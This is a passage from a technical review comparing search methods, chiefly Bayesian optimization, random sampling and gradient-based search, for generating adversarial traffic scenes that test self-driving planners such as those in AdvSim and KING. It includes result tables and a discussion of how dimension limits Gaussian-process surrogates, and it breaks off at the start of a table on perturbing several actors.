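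### Scoring the plan and choosing the next query

The simulator plays out the stack's five-second plan, and the scoring function adds the imitation and collision costs described earlier.

The surrogate is a standard Gaussian process, and the acquisition function is the upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 3, which strongly favours untested regions, as the worked example showed. The first 20 queries initialize the model, and the acquisition function selects the other 55. Awasthi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 20 initial queries suit a search with 4 to 10 variables. AdvSim has at least 16 variables if its time steps are no longer than one second. Wang and colleagues considered their search space small enough to leave out additive models and automatic subspace search, two techniques for searches with many variables.

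### Results for four stacks

AdvSim tested four stacks, perturbing one vehicle per scene in the main experiment. IL is a network that learned by imitation to output the ego vehicle's future path directly from lidar and map data. NMP and P3 are neural planners trained end to end that also produce readable intermediate results, such as the predicted positions of other vehicles. PLT is a modular stack whose planner combines several safety costs using learned weights.

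The table shows the share of the 409 validation scenes in which the plan collided with another actor.

| Stack | Within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, AdvSim | Within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, AdvSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% | 8.9% | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 2.6% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 1.3% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average five-second rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of about 136%, though Wang and colleagues describe it as "over 200% more". For P3, the number of colliding scenes rose from about 35 to about 131. IL performed worst on the original scenes but gained only about 20 collisions, which Wang and colleagues don't explain. The size of the rise doesn't measure the benefit of the Gaussian process, since any search with 75 attempts per scene would find some new collisions.

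Some failures involved road users other than the perturbed car. IL avoided a fast vehicle that was changing lane behind it and drove into the one in front. PLT hit a vehicle and two pedestrians hidden from its view at a crossroads. P3's plan avoided a collision in about two-thirds of the scenes. In examples from AdvSim, it changed lane to pass the perturbed bus, or stayed where it was because people were on the crossing.

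AdvSim also made the other modules less accurate. NMP's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, and PLT's fell from 83.5% to 75.2%. Despite these similar drops, PLT's plans suffered less than NMP's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to PLT's mix of hand-written and learned costs. P3 predicts which areas are occupied instead of detecting single vehicles. The accuracy of its map of the present scene fell by only 1.7 points while its collision rate almost quadrupled, so most of its new collisions probably come from prediction or planning. This evidence is indirect, because the accuracy measure covers all actors in view and missing a single pedestrian is enough to cause a crash.

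Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) checked this directly for a newer camera-based planner, DiffusionDrive, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. In 95.9% of its collisions on a closed-loop benchmark, the planner had detected the vehicle it hit. Their criterion was lenient, since they counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's detector recognised it at least half the time when it was 5 to 35 metres away.

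### Collisions after the third second

Three-quarters of the collisions in AdvSim's scenes happen between the third and fifth second of the plan, and 88% do for P3. A vehicle that keeps replanning would probably avoid some of these collisions, but an open-loop test cannot show which ones.

The problem is worse because the plan depends only on what the lidar shows in the observed second. With one-second time steps, at most 6 of the 16 search variables can influence the plan, four for the starting state and two for the first step. The other ten only determine where the actor goes afterwards, when the ego vehicle can no longer change its plan. To a large extent, the search can therefore use the first second of the actor's motion to provoke a plan and the rest to steer the actor into the planned path. The feasible set excludes actor trajectories that collide with the human driver's path, but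 not those that collide with the stack's own plan.

The other actors do not react either. In one example, P3 changes lane to avoid a reversing bus, and a vehicle behind P3 runs into it. That vehicle follows its recorded path and cannot brake, although a real driver might. Such scenes may still reveal a careless lane change, but a tester would have to check each one before calling it a failure.

Outside researchers also cannot rerun the 409 scenes or compare another search method on them, because UrbanScenarios is a private dataset from Uber's self-driving unit, where most of the team worked.

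### Retraining P3 on the scenes

Wang and colleagues also used the adversarial scenes as training data. They generated scenes from the training and validation sets, trained P3 for 80,000 iterations until it stopped improving, and then trained it for 10,000 more with the adversarial scenes from the training set added. The feasible set excludes any motion that would collide with the human driver's recorded path, so the network can still imitate that path.

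For comparison, the team retrained another copy of P3 on recorded scenes that they had selected for being difficult, without any perturbation.

| Version of P3 | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, AdvSim scenes | Distance from human path at 5 s, AdvSim scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.5% | 32.0% | 6.63 m |
| Retrained on difficult recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% | 5.98 m |
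| Retrained with AdvSim scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% | 5.72 m |

Retraining P3 with AdvSim scenes reduced its collision rate on adversarial scenes from 32.0% to 17.7% without making it worse on the original ones. But difficult recorded scenes alone account for 10.9 of the 14.3 percentage points, so a tester with a large archive of recordings could get most of the improvement without running a search. The perturbed scenes add 3.4 points, or about 14 of the 409 scenes, so few that another training run might give a different result.

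The figure of 17.7% also comes from scenes that the search made for the old version of P3. Schütt and colleagues' objection applies here, because a new search against the retrained network would probably find other motions that defeat it. Retraining also helped on scenes made for other stacks, but by less than the headline figures. It reduced P3's collision rate by 45% on scenes made for P3, but by about a fifth on scenes made for the other three stacks, which were less dangerous to P3 from the start. PLT's collision rate fell from 31.6% to 14.3% on scenes made for PLT, with smaller gains on the others.

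Using the human's recorded path as the training target is also questionable, because the human drove it when the other car was somewhere else. In the new scene, that path may pass within centimetres of the perturbed car, and the network still learns to follow it. Seyam and colleagues instead compute a new escape path for each scene. They reject any scene in which no path stays at least 4 metres from the attacking vehicle after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of the attacks.

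### Closed-loop work since 2021

The obvious next step is to run the same search while the stack keeps replanning. Simulators such as *UniSim* (2023) can now generate new sensor data at each step to match the ego vehicle's decisions. *UniSim* turns a single recorded log into a scene where the ego vehicle and other actors can leave their recorded paths, but a tester still has to supply the search.

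*Adv3D* (2023), which shares several authors with AdvSim, combines closed-loop lidar simulation with a search much like AdvSim's. The search uses a Gaussian process and the upper confidence bound to choose 100 queries in each of 100 highway scenes. But it changes only the shape of nearby vehicles, not their motion, and the paper names this as its main limitation. One query took about 12 minutes of GPU time, compared with roughly 3 seconds in AdvSim.

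The paper's comparison of open-loop and closed-loop searches is still relevant to AdvSim. The team ran the search once with the ego vehicle fixed to its recorded path and once in closed loop, then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop. For one stack, the shapes from the open-loop search had almost no effect. Average precision was 88.3%, against 88.2% with the original vehicles and 80.1% with the shapes from the closed-loop search. The result was less clear for the second stack, where both searches made driving similarly jerky (0.42 and 0.43 m/s³, against 0.32 originally) but only the closed-loop search made perception worse. AdvSim's trajectories might also be less effective in closed loop, but the experiment measured discomfort instead of collisions and did not test changes in motion.

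The closed-loop test most similar to AdvSim's search is much simpler. In *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), an attacking car at the head of a line of vehicles sets its throttle or braking at each time step. The cars behind use adaptive cruise control, which calculates acceleration from the gap and the difference in speed. The search looks for attacks that bring two of the cars behind dangerously close to each other while the attacker keeps a safe distance itself. Requiring that safe distance rules out the trivial attack in which the leading car brakes until another car hits it. The paper gives Bayesian optimization as an example of the kind of model that guides the search.

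Their earlier version let the attacker use only fixed patterns, such as a sine wave with adjustable frequency and amplitude. This kept the search space small but restricted the manoeuvres, and the team reports that choosing actions freely led to manoeuvres the patterns had missed. However, every car moves in a straight line, so the search doesn't cover steering, and a cruise controller of this kind is far simpler than a driving stack that has to interpret sensor data.

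Seyam and colleagues use nearly the same variables as AdvSim, an acceleration and a steering angle at each time step, and the same bicycle model. Their search queries a differentiable copy of the planner instead of the planner itself, which needs camera images. Rendering one six-camera clip of 5.4 seconds takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so AdvSim's 75 queries would take about 105 GPU-hours for a single scene. They make the copy by placing a small trained network in front of the planner's own planning module. The copy reads the true positions of the other vehicles and needs no images. Unlike a Gaussian process, which predicts the score, it predicts the plan and supplies gradients. The copy also replans at several points as the attacking vehicle moves, so the attack has to work against a planner that reacts.

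The search for 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering them took another 70. Collision rates on the closed-loop benchmark NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for a second planner, SparseDrive, after fine-tuning on these scenes. The benchmark uses its own collision scenes, so this is stronger evidence of a general improvement than P3's result on scenes made by AdvSim. Searching with a planner copy that reads true positions saves computation, but it cannot reveal the perception failures that AdvSim found by editing the lidar data.

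## Comparison with random, evolutionary and gradient-based search

Bayesian optimization justifies its added complexity only if it finds more failures than simpler searches do with the same amount of simulation. Two studies that compared them on whole trajectories got different results. In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues found Bayesian optimization clearly better than most of the other black-box methods they tried. In KING, Hanselmann and colleagues found it no better than random sampling and much worse than a gradient-based search.

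### The rival methods

SimBA, which Wang and colleagues call random search, is a greedy variant of random sampling. It changes one randomly chosen variable by a fixed step, keeps the change if the score rises, and otherwise steps in the opposite direction.

Evolutionary algorithms generate new candidates from good earlier ones. AdvSim's genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations with a population of 32 candidates. In each generation it picked parents with a probability proportional to their scores, altered some of their values at random and kept the best candidate. CMA-ES draws its candidates from a normal distribution, moving the centre towards the best scorers and stretching the distribution along directions that have led to better scores.

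Gradient estimators use scores alone to estimate which direction of change raises the score. NES (natural evolution strategies) tests random changes around the current candidate and averages the results into an estimated direction. Bandit-TD starts each estimate from the previous one, so it needs fewer queries.

### AdvSim: the best result with the fewest queries

Wang and colleagues ran five methods against the P3 planner, with the same score and the same feasible sets.

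| Method | Queries per scene | GPU time per scene | Collisions within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | – | – | 8.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 75 | 4 min | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 80 min | 23.3% |
| NES | 400 | 20 min | 19.1% |
| SimBA | 100 | 5 min | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 5 min | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimization had the smallest budget, which favoured the other methods. Its lead over SimBA, Bandit-TD and NES is too large to be due to chance. Its lead over the genetic algorithm is 5.2 points, or about 21 of the 409 scenes, which could be due to chance. If the gap between this 28.5% and the 32.0% in the paper's other tables comes from running the search again, a rerun alone can move the result by 3.5 points. Even a tie with the genetic algorithm would be a good result, because the genetic algorithm used 21 times as many queries.

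Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of search variables and the rough score described earlier. AdvSim's projection step probably adds to the roughness, because slightly different proposals can lead to the same test. When that happens, the estimated gradient is zero and SimBA finds no improvement in either direction. Bayesian optimization takes larger steps because of its high exploration multiplier, so it is less likely to get stuck. If so, part of its lead comes from AdvSim's projection step, which makes small steps less effective.

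SimBA also could explore little of the search space. Each of its 100 iterations changed one variable by an eighth of that variable's range. With 16 variables, each gets about six changes, and with 124 variables some would get none. The score rewards distance from the human path, but P3's plans ended closer to that path under SimBA (4.35 metres on average) than in the original scenes (4.74 metres), so either the search was barely working or the SimBA figure is wrong.

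### The baseline that AdvSim lacks

None of the four competing methods samples uniformly from the feasible set, although this would be the easiest baseline to add. AdvSim builds this set before the search starts, so a tester could draw 75 trajectories from it, run them all and keep the worst. In a scene with only 100 feasible trajectories, these tests would have a 75% chance of including the worst one.

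The result for larger sets depends on what fraction of the trajectories cause a collision. If 5% do, 75 random draws have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If 1% do, the chance is 53%, and a good surrogate model could raise it substantially.

The genetic algorithm starts from 32 candidates and never discards its best one, so its final score is at least as high as the best of those 32. If the starting candidates were random, 32 random perturbations would probably have produced collisions in no more than about 23% of scenes. Bayesian optimization could therefore be better than random sampling, but this isn't conclusive, because 75 random draws would find more collisions than 32, and because random perturbations are not spread evenly over the feasible set after projection.

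The genetic algorithm's result also suggests that most feasible sets contain many more than 100 trajectories. In a set of 100, 1,600 queries would probably have found the worst trajectory, and no other method could have done better.

### KING: level with random sampling

Hanselmann and colleagues compared the methods in CARLA on 80 routes, each with one, two and four perturbed cars, for a total of 240 searches per method. The stack was AIM-BEV, a neural planner trained by imitation. Its input is a top-down map showing the true positions of other vehicles, so perception cannot fail. Each simulation ran in closed loop for 20 seconds, with four time steps per second.

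A search succeeded if the ego vehicle collided with a perturbed car while all perturbed cars stayed on the road and clear of one another. Each method had 180 seconds on one GPU per search. The iteration counts below are 180 seconds divided by the average time per iteration.

| Method | Iterations in 180 s | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 130 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
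| Bayesian optimization | 104 | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| SimBA | 130 | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| CMA-ES | 129 | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Bandit-TD | 41 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% |
| KING | 95 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| KING with full gradients | 55 | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% |

Random sampling, Bayesian optimization, SimBA and CMA-ES each succeeded in 154 to 164 of the 240 searches. Chance alone would produce differences that small, so the study shows no ranking among the four. KING succeeded in 198, which is a real gain. The abstract's "20% higher success rate" is KING's relative improvement over CMA-ES, and the absolute difference is 14 percentage points.

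The baseline figures are the same in the preprint and the conference version; only the last row changed, from 75.8% to 79.2%. The overall figure for Bayesian optimization is one search lower than its three columns imply, which makes no practical difference.

The search times explain part of the tie. Random sampling took an average of 9.7 seconds per search, or about seven simulations, to reach a collision in half of the scenarios. Bayesian optimization took 14.3 seconds, but its first 20 simulations were random draws. With one, two and four cars, it reached the halfway mark before the Gaussian process had chosen any tests. Half of the scenarios were therefore too easy for any search method to show an advantage.

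The harder half separates the methods. Of the remaining 120 searches, random sampling solved 40, Bayesian optimization 36 and KING 78.

### How KING gets gradients from a black box

KING's score is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest perturbed car, averaged over the run, with penalties for leaving the road or hitting other perturbed cars. Changing the other car's acceleration or steering aₜ at time t affects this cost C in two ways:

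$$
\frac{\mathrm{d}C}{\mathrm{d}a_t}=\underbrace{\sum_{u>t}\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_u}\,\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial a_t}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{u>t}\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^{0}_u}\,\frac{\partial s^{0}_u}{\partial a_t}}_{\text{indirect}}
$$

Here s is the state of the other car and s⁰ the state of the ego vehicle at a later time u. The direct part needs only the bicycle model. In the cut-in, it gives the change in braking that would bring the other car closer to the ego vehicle's position on the last run. The indirect part describes how the ego vehicle would respond, and computing it requires differentiating the stack and the renderer.

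KING drops the indirect part of the gradient, which accounts for the ego vehicle's reaction. The gradient is therefore wrong whenever the ego vehicle reacts, but the next simulation includes the reaction and the search corrects itself. Including the indirect part raised the time per iteration from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds and gave a slightly lower success rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

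An iteration of KING takes 38% longer than a simulation in random search, but it gives the gradient of the objective with respect to all of its variables, of which there are at least 160. A black-box method gets only the value of the objective from the same simulation.

Gradient-based search can work even when the stack is a black box. Hanselmann and colleagues ran KING against TransFuser, which drives from camera and lidar data, with CARLA's non-differentiable renderer, and provoked collisions in at least 80% of scenarios with four cars. The tester needs only the positions of the vehicles, a motion model and a score that depends directly on where the perturbed car is, so inaccessible code alone is not a reason to choose Bayesian optimization.

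That last condition excludes some important failures. In AdvSim's bus scene, the perturbed bus leads the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian. If the score is the distance between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, the bus's motion changes it only through the stack's reaction, so the direct gradient is zero. The same holds for a score based on the ego vehicle's braking or its distance from the human driver's path. Bayesian optimization can use all these scores.

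### Why the two comparisons disagree

Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the tie in KING's experiments. In *Supplementary Material for KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) report sweeping Bayesian optimization's exploration multiplier from 0.1 to 10 and its number of initial points from 1 to 50. They chose 20 initial points throughout, with multipliers of 5 for one car, 10 for two and 0.1 for four. These multipliers follow no pattern, ranging from strong exploration to an almost greedy search. The simplest reading is that the multiplier hardly mattered, as happens when a surrogate model has learned little about the score. However, the sweep did not include the kernel or its length scales, and Tu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed how much those can matter.

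The algorithms that AdvSim compares with Bayesian optimization may have been tuned less thoroughly. Wang and colleagues list one setting for each algorithm and no sweep, and for NES and Bandit-TD they used a public implementation written for attacks on image classifiers. Bandit-TD came last in both AdvSim and KING, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain its poor result in AdvSim. SimBA's poor result in AdvSim is more doubtful, because SimBA matched Bayesian optimization in KING after a sweep of its step size.

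Measuring the budget in seconds also puts Bayesian optimization at a disadvantage when simulations are fast. In KING's experiments, fitting the model and choosing the next candidate added 0.2 seconds per iteration with one car and 0.6 seconds with four. With four cars, Bayesian optimization ran 28% fewer simulations than random sampling. The smaller number of simulations may explain some of its five-point deficit with four cars, but not the tie with two cars or the negligible lead with one. The overhead would hardly matter if each simulation took minutes.

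The most obvious difference between KING and AdvSim is the number of search variables. KING sets two values per car at each of 80 time steps, which makes 160 variables for one car, 320 for two and 640 for four. The search runs around 100 simulations, fewer than the number of variables in every setting, and a Gaussian process can learn little about so many variables from so few points. AdvSim uses 75 queries for somewhere between 16 and 124 variables, depending on the length of its time steps, so the difference in simulations per variable may be large or almost absent.

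Results from other studies fit this explanation only loosely. Zhu and colleagues' surrogate far outperformed sampling with six variables, but Ghosh and colleagues' also outperformed it with 100, on a simple controller. The number of variables matters less than how many of them affect the score and how smoothly the score changes with them.

AdvSim's projection also avoids wasting queries on implausible motions. KING's black-box searches have no such projection, so they must learn from penalties to keep the cars on the road for 20 seconds, during which small steering changes add up. With four cars, the test is spoiled if any one of them leaves the road. A surrogate model then has to learn the shape of the road as well as the weaknesses of the stack.

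Closed-loop testing may make the search harder still. In AdvSim's open-loop tests, the search mostly has to steer the actor into the ego vehicle's fixed path, a geometric problem with a fairly regular score. In closed loop, the ego vehicle moves away as the actor approaches, and a small early change can lead to a different manoeuvre. Neither study ran the same search in both settings, so this explanation is untested.

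Random sampling did as well as the black-box optimizers in KING's experiments, most likely because of the number of variables combined with the lack of a filter on implausible motions. KING and AdvSim may not disagree, though, because AdvSim never tested random sampling.

### Attacking a copy of the planner

In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues published the search described in the previous section, which attacks a differentiable copy of a camera-based planner. In the copy, a small network with 0.83 million parameters stands in for perception, while the two full planners have 86 and 92 million. To train this network, the team ran the planner on recorded driving and stored its internal features and planned trajectories. The network learns to reproduce the features and, when its output passes through the frozen planning module, the trajectories.

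The search starts from up to 60 candidate attacks per scene and improves each with up to 40 gradient steps. It sorts the results into a grid of 25 cells by the timing and angle of contact, and keeps the attack in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle. This prevents it from returning the same cut-in repeatedly. The final set contains one attack from each scene.

Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take about 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes, because each candidate would require a rendered video. Their own search took 30 GPU-hours. They didn't run the gradient-free search, but 60 videos per scene at 1.4 GPU-hours each come to 4,200 GPU-hours, close to their estimate.

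On ordinary driving data, when the copy of the planner SparseDrive predicted a collision, the real planner also collided 60% of the time. For DiffusionDrive, it was 67%. Collisions occur in fewer than 2% of these samples, so the copies are much better than guessing. But they detected only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so the search cannot find a large share of the planners' weaknesses.

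After rendering, the real SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50. Each collision took 3 to 4 GPU-hours to find, including the 70 GPU-hours for rendering. A gradient-free search with 60 videos per scene would use 84 GPU-hours per scene, even if it found a collision in every scene. To match the 3 to 4 GPU-hours, Bayesian optimization would need to find a collision within three videos, and it normally uses more than that for its initial points.

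This advantage exists because video is slow to produce. AdvSim only edits lidar data, so its 75 queries take about 4 minutes and a copy would save little time. The copy also requires access to the planner's weights and internal features, which an outside tester usually lacks.

Training a planner on scenes made against a different planner reduces its collision rate less than training it on scenes made against its own copy. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points with scenes made against its own copy, but by only 6.7 points with scenes made against SparseDrive's. It fell by 3.2 points with scripted scenes, which placed stationary and oncoming vehicles on the ego vehicle's route. The choice of scenes mattered less for SparseDrive, whose rate fell by 15.8 points with its own scenes, 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's and 10.1 with the scripted ones.

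The earlier paper *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* also uses a stand-in for the planner to obtain gradients. Its method searches over the internal variables of a learned traffic model, which keeps the motions realistic. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that this method was not compared with black-box search.

### Training a generator of dangerous scenes

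All the methods so far start a new search for every scene. AdvScene, introduced in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead trains a generator once and then needs no search for new scenes. It decides where another vehicle starts and where it is heading. A fixed driving policy then controls that vehicle, so its behaviour isn't adversarial.

They chose starting positions because recorded scenes often contain little interaction between the ego vehicle and other road users. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings, and no other road user is within 10 metres in 30% of the first frames.

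AdvScene first learns to generate realistic scenes from the Waymo data. It then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from closed-loop simulation, to adjust the part that places the extra vehicle. It treats the driving policy under test as a black box. The highest reward goes to collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, and smaller ones go to short times to collision and close approaches. These intermediate rewards serve the same purpose as a graded failure score.

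Tests of AdvScene covered 12 combinations of driving policies, with 1,000 generated scenes for each scene generator. The ego vehicle caused collisions in 0.97% of AdvScene's scenes, compared with 0.15% of recorded scenes. Time to collision was below 3 seconds in 5.6% of AdvScene's scenes, compared with 1.3% of recorded scenes. The collision rates are far below the roughly 65% in KING's experiments, but they measure single scenes without a search and count only collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault.

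Wu and colleagues also compared AdvScene with drawing several scenes from the untuned generator and keeping the most dangerous. Matching one scene from AdvScene took about eight draws. This gain is substantial for a tester who wants thousands of scenes but modest for one who can already run 75 simulations per scene. The comparison leaves out the simulations used for training, and the team repeated this training for each combination of policies. The tuned generator did not transfer to policies outside its training, so a new version of the stack may require training again.

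AdvScene could choose a promising starting scene, and Bayesian optimization could then perturb the motion within it. AdvScene's evaluation did not test this combination or include Bayesian optimization among its baselines.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison of search methods should give each one the same stack, starting scenes, search variables, limits and failure score, and should treat implausible motions the same way for all of them. If one method projects its candidates onto a feasible set and another only penalizes infeasible ones, the comparison partly measures the effect of that difference.

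Every comparison of these methods should include random sampling from the feasible set. It should also give each method the same number of trial runs on a separate set of tuning scenes, because a tester who tunes only the favoured method will usually find that it performs best.

Results at a single budget can also mislead. In KING's experiments, a few random tests solved half of the scenarios, which makes any difference between methods look smaller. Plotting the share of scenes solved against the number of simulations would show where a surrogate model begins to help, and plotting it against computing time would include the model's overhead.

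A study can also test the effect of dimension directly. In KING's scenes, holding each acceleration and steering value for five seconds instead of a quarter of a second would reduce one car's 160 variables to 8. If Bayesian optimization outperformed random sampling with 8 variables but not with 160, dimension would be the likely cause. Running both versions with and without a feasible set would isolate the effect of that set.

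To reliably detect a five-point difference at success rates near 65%, the study would need roughly 1,450 searches per method if the methods ran on different scenes. At 180 seconds each, that is about 73 GPU-hours per method, which is feasible for a planner as fast as AIM-BEV. Running all methods on the same scenes and comparing them scene by scene would reduce the number of searches needed.

Finally, the study should count avoidable collisions separately. A rule-based expert driver with full information could not solve about a fifth of KING's scenarios. The published success rates for the other methods count any collision with a perturbed car that stayed within the rules, whether or not a better driver could have avoided it, so a method could rank first by producing unavoidable collisions.

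## Limits set by the number of search variables

Bayesian optimization only matched random sampling in KING's experiments, most likely because there were so many search variables. This is also why testers script scenarios instead of letting the search control every movement. A scripted scenario has a handful of variables, but a free trajectory has two for each actor at each time step. Halving the time step doubles the number of variables, although the actors can follow almost the same paths.

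### Variables and simulations

The table sets the number of variables in several searches against the number of simulations each search ran.

| Search | Variables | Simulations | Simulations per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schütt and colleagues, junction | 3 | 430 | 143 |
| Tu and colleagues | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Zhu and colleagues, five cars | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, distance readings | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
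| AdvSim, one actor | 16 to 124 | 75 | 0.6 to 4.7 |
| AdvSim, five actors | 80 to 620 | 75 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| KING, one actor | 160 | 123 | 0.8 |
| KING, four actors | 640 | 87 | 0.1 |

The AdvSim rows are ranges because the length of AdvSim's time steps is unknown. Even with one-second steps, five actors need 80 variables.

A linear model of the score has one slope per variable plus a constant. With 640 variables, even this simple model has 641 unknowns, which 87 simulations cannot determine. A Gaussian process can also fit curves, so it depends even more on its assumptions about the score.

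### Why queries stop informing each other

A Gaussian process relies on similar past queries, and with many variables almost no two candidates are similar.

Suppose a tester rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1 and draws two candidates at random. Their squared difference in any one variable averages 1/6, so with d variables their squared distance averages d/6. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5, or half of each variable's range, the correlation between two scores at that distance is

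$$
\exp\left(-\frac{d/6}{2\times 0.5^{2}}\right) = e^{-d/3}
$$

The last column gives a rough estimate for the closest of 75 random queries, because that query influences the prediction most.

| Variables | Average squared distance | Correlation at that distance | Correlation with the nearest of 75 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
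| 24 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 26.7 | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

With five variables, as in the motorway cut-in, 75 queries cover the space well enough that every candidate is near a query that helps predict its outcome. An AdvSim actor with ten time steps would have 24 variables, and the nearest query would then give almost no information about a new candidate.

With 160 variables, the model's prediction at a typical candidate is almost the same as before any test. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1, an upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 3 gives such a candidate a value within roughly 10⁻¹⁸ of 3. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds all these values to exactly 3. The acquisition function is then flat almost everywhere, so the search becomes random sampling but takes more computation.

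Any preference the acquisition function still has can be harmful. Uncertainty is greatest far from past queries, and the farthest points are corners of the search space, where every variable is at a limit. At a corner, a car brakes fully for a quarter of a second and might accelerate fully for the next. KING's black-box searches did not use a feasible set to correct such motions.

With a Matérn kernel, correlation falls more slowly with distance. For ν = 5/2 and the same length scale, the correlation at the average distance is 0.005 for 24 variables and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for 160, which is still far too small to help.

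These figures assume that the queries are spread across the whole space and that the length scale is 0.5. A tester can change either assumption. For instance, the search can stay close to one good result, where neighbouring queries are informative. Two of the remedies below change one of these assumptions.

### What the regret bound promises

The theory of the upper confidence bound shows the same dependence on dimension. Srinivas and colleagues bound the regret R_T, the total shortfall against the best possible choice over T queries, by

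$$
R_T = O^{*}\!\left(\sqrt{d\,T\,\gamma_T}\right)
$$

where O* leaves out logarithmic factors. The quantity γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy queries could reveal about the function. It depends on the kernel:

$$
\gamma_T = O\!\left((\log T)^{d+1}\right)\ \text{(squared exponential)}, \qquad \gamma_T = O\!\left(T^{\frac{d(d+1)}{2\nu+d(d+1)}}\log T\right)\ \text{(Matérn)}
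$$

For the squared exponential, the factor (log T)^(d + 1) grows quickly with d in a short search. At T = 75, the natural logarithm of T is 4.3, so each added dimension multiplies the factor by 4.3. Srinivas and colleagues describe the dependence on dimension as weak because d appears only as a power of log T, but that description holds only for very long searches.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall over T queries cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. Setting the unknown constants to 1 gives a rough idea of when that happens. For the Matérn kernel, the last column shows the factor by which the number of queries must grow to halve the bound on the average shortfall per query.

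| Variables | Queries before the squared exponential bound is informative | Factor of extra queries to halve the Matérn bound (ν = 5/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90 | 21 |
| 5 | about 24 million | 16,384 |
| 16 | more than 10³¹ | about 10³³ |

Bayesian optimization may still work with five variables, because the table gives only upper bounds on how bad the result can be, and real scores are often easier to optimize than the worst case. With six variables, Zhu and colleagues' surrogate model far outperformed sampling. But for any number of driving simulations that is practical to run, the theorem provides no guarantee beyond very few variables.

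The theorem also depends on assumptions that a driving stack may not meet. It covers functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that the search uses, and the kernel must be smooth enough to rule out erratic functions. The squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν above 2 qualify, but the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, which Moss and colleagues chose, does not.

A stack's score is one fixed function, not a random draw. For fixed functions that satisfy a smoothness condition, Srinivas and colleagues prove a weaker bound that grows as γ_T√T. With their estimate of γ_T for the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, this bound grows faster than T for two or more variables and so guarantees nothing. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports later work that achieves the stronger bound for fixed functions too, so part of the gap came from the proof and the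 algorithm, not from the problem.

The proof also requires the exploration multiplier to grow roughly with the square root of the number of variables, but AdvSim keeps it at 3. Small multipliers have some experimental support, since Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing the squared multiplier by five. However, their artificial test functions had only one variable.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

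Practitioners often say that Bayesian optimization works for up to about 20 variables. A prominent source is Frazier's 2018 tutorial, whose abstract describes the method as best suited to fewer than 20 dimensions. Frazier writes in the introduction that most successful applications have had at most 20, so the figure summarizes experience and is not a mathematical limit. *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization with BoTorch, GPyTorch and Ax* (2019) repeats the abstract's sentence almost word for word, with "hyperparameters" in place of "dimensions".

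A few years earlier, Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) had put the usual limit lower, at about 10, in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*. They also list searches that went far beyond it with other surrogate models, including one over 238 parameters of a vision system and one with random forests over 768 parameters of a machine-learning toolkit. They caution that these models' uncertainty estimates are weak and can fail even on very simple functions.

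Frazier's limit of 20 variables is one of several typical conditions he lists, and trajectory searches don't meet several of the others. He also assumes a budget of up to a few hundred evaluations, a continuous score and a feasible set with a simple shape, such as a box. AdvSim has 75 queries, a discontinuous score and a feasible set made up of the trajectories that passed its checks, so a limit of 20 is probably too generous for it. The same limit would have been too strict for Ghosh and colleagues, who beat random sampling with 100 variables on a simple controller.

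### Perturbing several actors at once

Of these studies, AdvSim's experiment with one to five perturbed actors comes closest to directly testing the effect of dimension. It used the P3 stack, and the table gives averages over the 409 validation scenes.

| Perturbed actors | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Accuracy of predicted occupancy at 5 s (F1) |
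|---|---|---|---|---|
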